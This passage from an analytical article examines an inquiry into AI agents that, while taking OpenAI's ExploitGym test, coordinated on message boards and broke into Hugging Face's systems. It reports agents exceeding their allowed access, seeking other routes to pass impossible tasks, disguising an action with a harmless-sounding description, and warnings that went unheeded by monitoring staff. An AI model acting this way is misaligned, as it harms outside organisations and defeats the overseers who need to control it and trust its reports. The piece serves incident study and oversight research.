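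Conduct is better evidence of an agent's motives when it goes against the agent's own interests. Several agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn from the result. This is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. But most of those agents already believed that they would fail, so they may have had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate in some settings, and agents may have treated requests from the board as instructions.

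What the agents didn't write is harder to interpret. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. They also found very little reasoning about hiding from people, as opposed to getting past automatic checks. The agents may have had no wish to deceive anyone at OpenAI, or they may never have considered it because no human seemed to be watching.

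A direct test would be to restart an agent just before it joined, delete the sentence about the scorer from its reasoning, and see whether it still joins. This resembles patching a network's activations, except that it edits text. The investigators couldn't do it because OpenAI had cut off access to the model that drove the intrusion.

### The model that read the transcripts

Nobody could have read all these records in six days. A transcript of a million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at an ordinary pace. Reading 1,300 such transcripts would take one person more than thirty working years. Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and used about $400,000 in free computing credits from the company.

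GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the intrusion. About 5% of the agents were running it, and the rest were running an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised what it was doing with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

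Sol also made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a figure and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They think its summaries may have made the agents' reasoning look more innocent, and their activities better coordinated, than they were.

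These weaknesses matter most for findings that require judgement. A person can check in a minute whether a particular agent posted a particular message. Deciding whether an agent's main motive was the scorer or the solutions is harder, and the investigators mostly relied on Sol's labels. Two people could have labelled 30 of the 100 agents independently and compared their answers with each other's and with Sol's. A model from another developer could have labelled all of them. Neither check would have guaranteed the right answer, but a large disagreement would have suggested that the labels were unreliable.

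### Impossible tasks, a shared service and a crowd

Wijk and colleagues also attribute the agents' conduct to the design of the test. Many of ExploitGym's tasks couldn't be solved in the intended way, so the agents assigned to them kept looking for another way to pass. The agents noticed each other because they shared a service for installing software that didn't hide one user's activity from another. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some of them for days, which gave them time for ambitious projects and other agents to work with.

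OpenAI provides the best figures on the first of these factors. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Per task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the others. This comparison is possible because OpenAI knows how many tasks of each kind there were. Collections of incidents usually lack such counts.

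An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, which would be at least 269. Either that estimate is too high, or models had produced accepted answers to at least 71 of those tasks, presumably by some other route.

OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of having an impossible task. An agent with an impossible task doesn't finish early, so it has more time to come across the board, and it also needs more help. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could compare agents with the same reasoning allowance but different tasks, and agents with the same task but different allowances.

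The message boards are evidence that the conditions were important. Agents had created one in May, and after OpenAI replaced the shared service on 6 July, they created another within two days. Hours later, another agent set up the main board without knowing about the one before it. When agents repeatedly make the same discovery separately, one agent's quirk is unlikely to be the cause. But many of these agents ran the same research model, which OpenAI had trained while an earlier board was in use. They may have built new boards because the conditions encouraged it, or because training had taught them to look for one.

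To measure each factor's contribution, someone would have to run every combination of the three, as with the changes to GPT-4o's training. The investigators couldn't do this with the research model.

Another difficulty is that the agents influenced one another. Only about 20% of those on the board were working on Hugging Face before one of them reported a successful way in, and soon afterwards over 90% were. If OpenAI reran 1,200 agents on a shared board, it would get one result rather than 1,200 independent ones, because the outcome might depend on whether a single agent found a way in. To learn how often such conditions lead to an intrusion, OpenAI would have to rerun the whole group many times.

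During ExploitGym, the agents ran without the usual instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. After the incident, OpenAI also tested the effect of adding them, using a new evaluation that measured how often a model broke into systems outside its task. It found in preliminary experiments that adding the instructions and software could make such break-ins over 100 times rarer. The result doesn't show whether the instructions or the software caused the reduction, or whether they would still work on an agent surrounded by hundreds of others urging it to join.

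OpenAI's shared service doesn't seem to have been the whole problem. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also broke into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### The warnings that didn't travel

The structural explanation leaves out how OpenAI supervised the agents, because the seven questions didn't cover it. OpenAI's own report partly fills the gap. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents that were taking ExploitGym and using a message board. Staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

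A week later the agents' activity overloaded the shared service. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Its report says that the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. An investigator using CAST would recognise this as missing feedback, like Uber's unwatched videos. Here, people had received the information but either hadn't passed it on or hadn't seen why it mattered. OpenAI doesn't say which happened, or what on-call staff had been told to do about agents that broke out of a test.

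OpenAI also examined training, which the outside inquiry couldn't do. It reviewed the reasoning its models wrote during training and found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings over one training run. Some were rewarded for tasks they completed this way. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds rose sharply. OpenAI concludes that the rewards reinforced these habits. That's plausible, and it resembles the company's explanation for the goblins, but the model was also becoming more capable, which could have had the same effect. Retraining it without those rewards would help show whether they were responsible.

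According to CyberScoop, OpenAI decided that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued the wrong goals) as of security. Its report also attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The intrusion may have been rare, but it arose from common conditions. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and the test was known to include impossible tasks.

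### What outsiders asked for and what they got

In late July, before the inquiry began, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents like this one and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR thought these researchers would need. Comparing that with the access the inquiry had shows which kinds of explanation it could not provide.

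| Access METR asked for | What the inquiry had | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with small gaps | What agents did, and what they wrote beforehand |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | How OpenAI collected the records |
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model | Whether agents behave differently under other conditions |
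| Searches of training data | None | How often similar behaviour occurred in training |
| Retraining without some of the data | None | Whether that data caused the behaviour |

Some critics have said the inquiry shouldn't count as independent. OpenAI chose the period and supplied the data, and it could edit the report and decide whether to invite the same people next time. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They didn't want to discourage companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and they say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

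The criticism is fair, but it applies more to what the report leaves out than to what it says. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them better data after they had pointed out gaps, and the investigators published a view of the agents' motives that differs from the company's. There's little reason to doubt that about 700 agents took part. But the report's explanation covers impossible tasks and a shared service, and leaves out the staff who saw a message board in June and let the test continue. The NTSB, which chose its own questions after the Uber crash, made the company's supervision its main subject.

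Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 automated actions on its systems, The Decoder reports, so it could establish what the intruders had done there. It had no access to the agents' reasoning or instructions, so it couldn't have discovered that they were trying to pass a test. A company that runs agents built by someone else would have more information than that. It would have the agents' instructions, their permissions and a log of what they did, and it could rerun the agents with different instructions. But it couldn't find out what had happened in training.

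### Records worth keeping

Better records would have made some of the open questions easy to answer. If OpenAI had logged the time of every action, nobody would have had to reconstruct the times. A random sample of agents that never found the message board would have provided a comparison group. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the restart in July, although agents had been using message boards for two months by then. OpenAI says it preserved the storage from the service it shut down on 5 July, so the earlier messages may still exist.

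The research model still exists too. OpenAI encrypted it and barred even its own researchers from using it, an understandable precaution after it broke into another company. But investigators would need to run the model to answer the questions about motive and about each condition's effect. They could put a copy on isolated machines, give it an impossible task and a mock message board, and see whether it still joins an attack on a mock company after learning how the test is scored.
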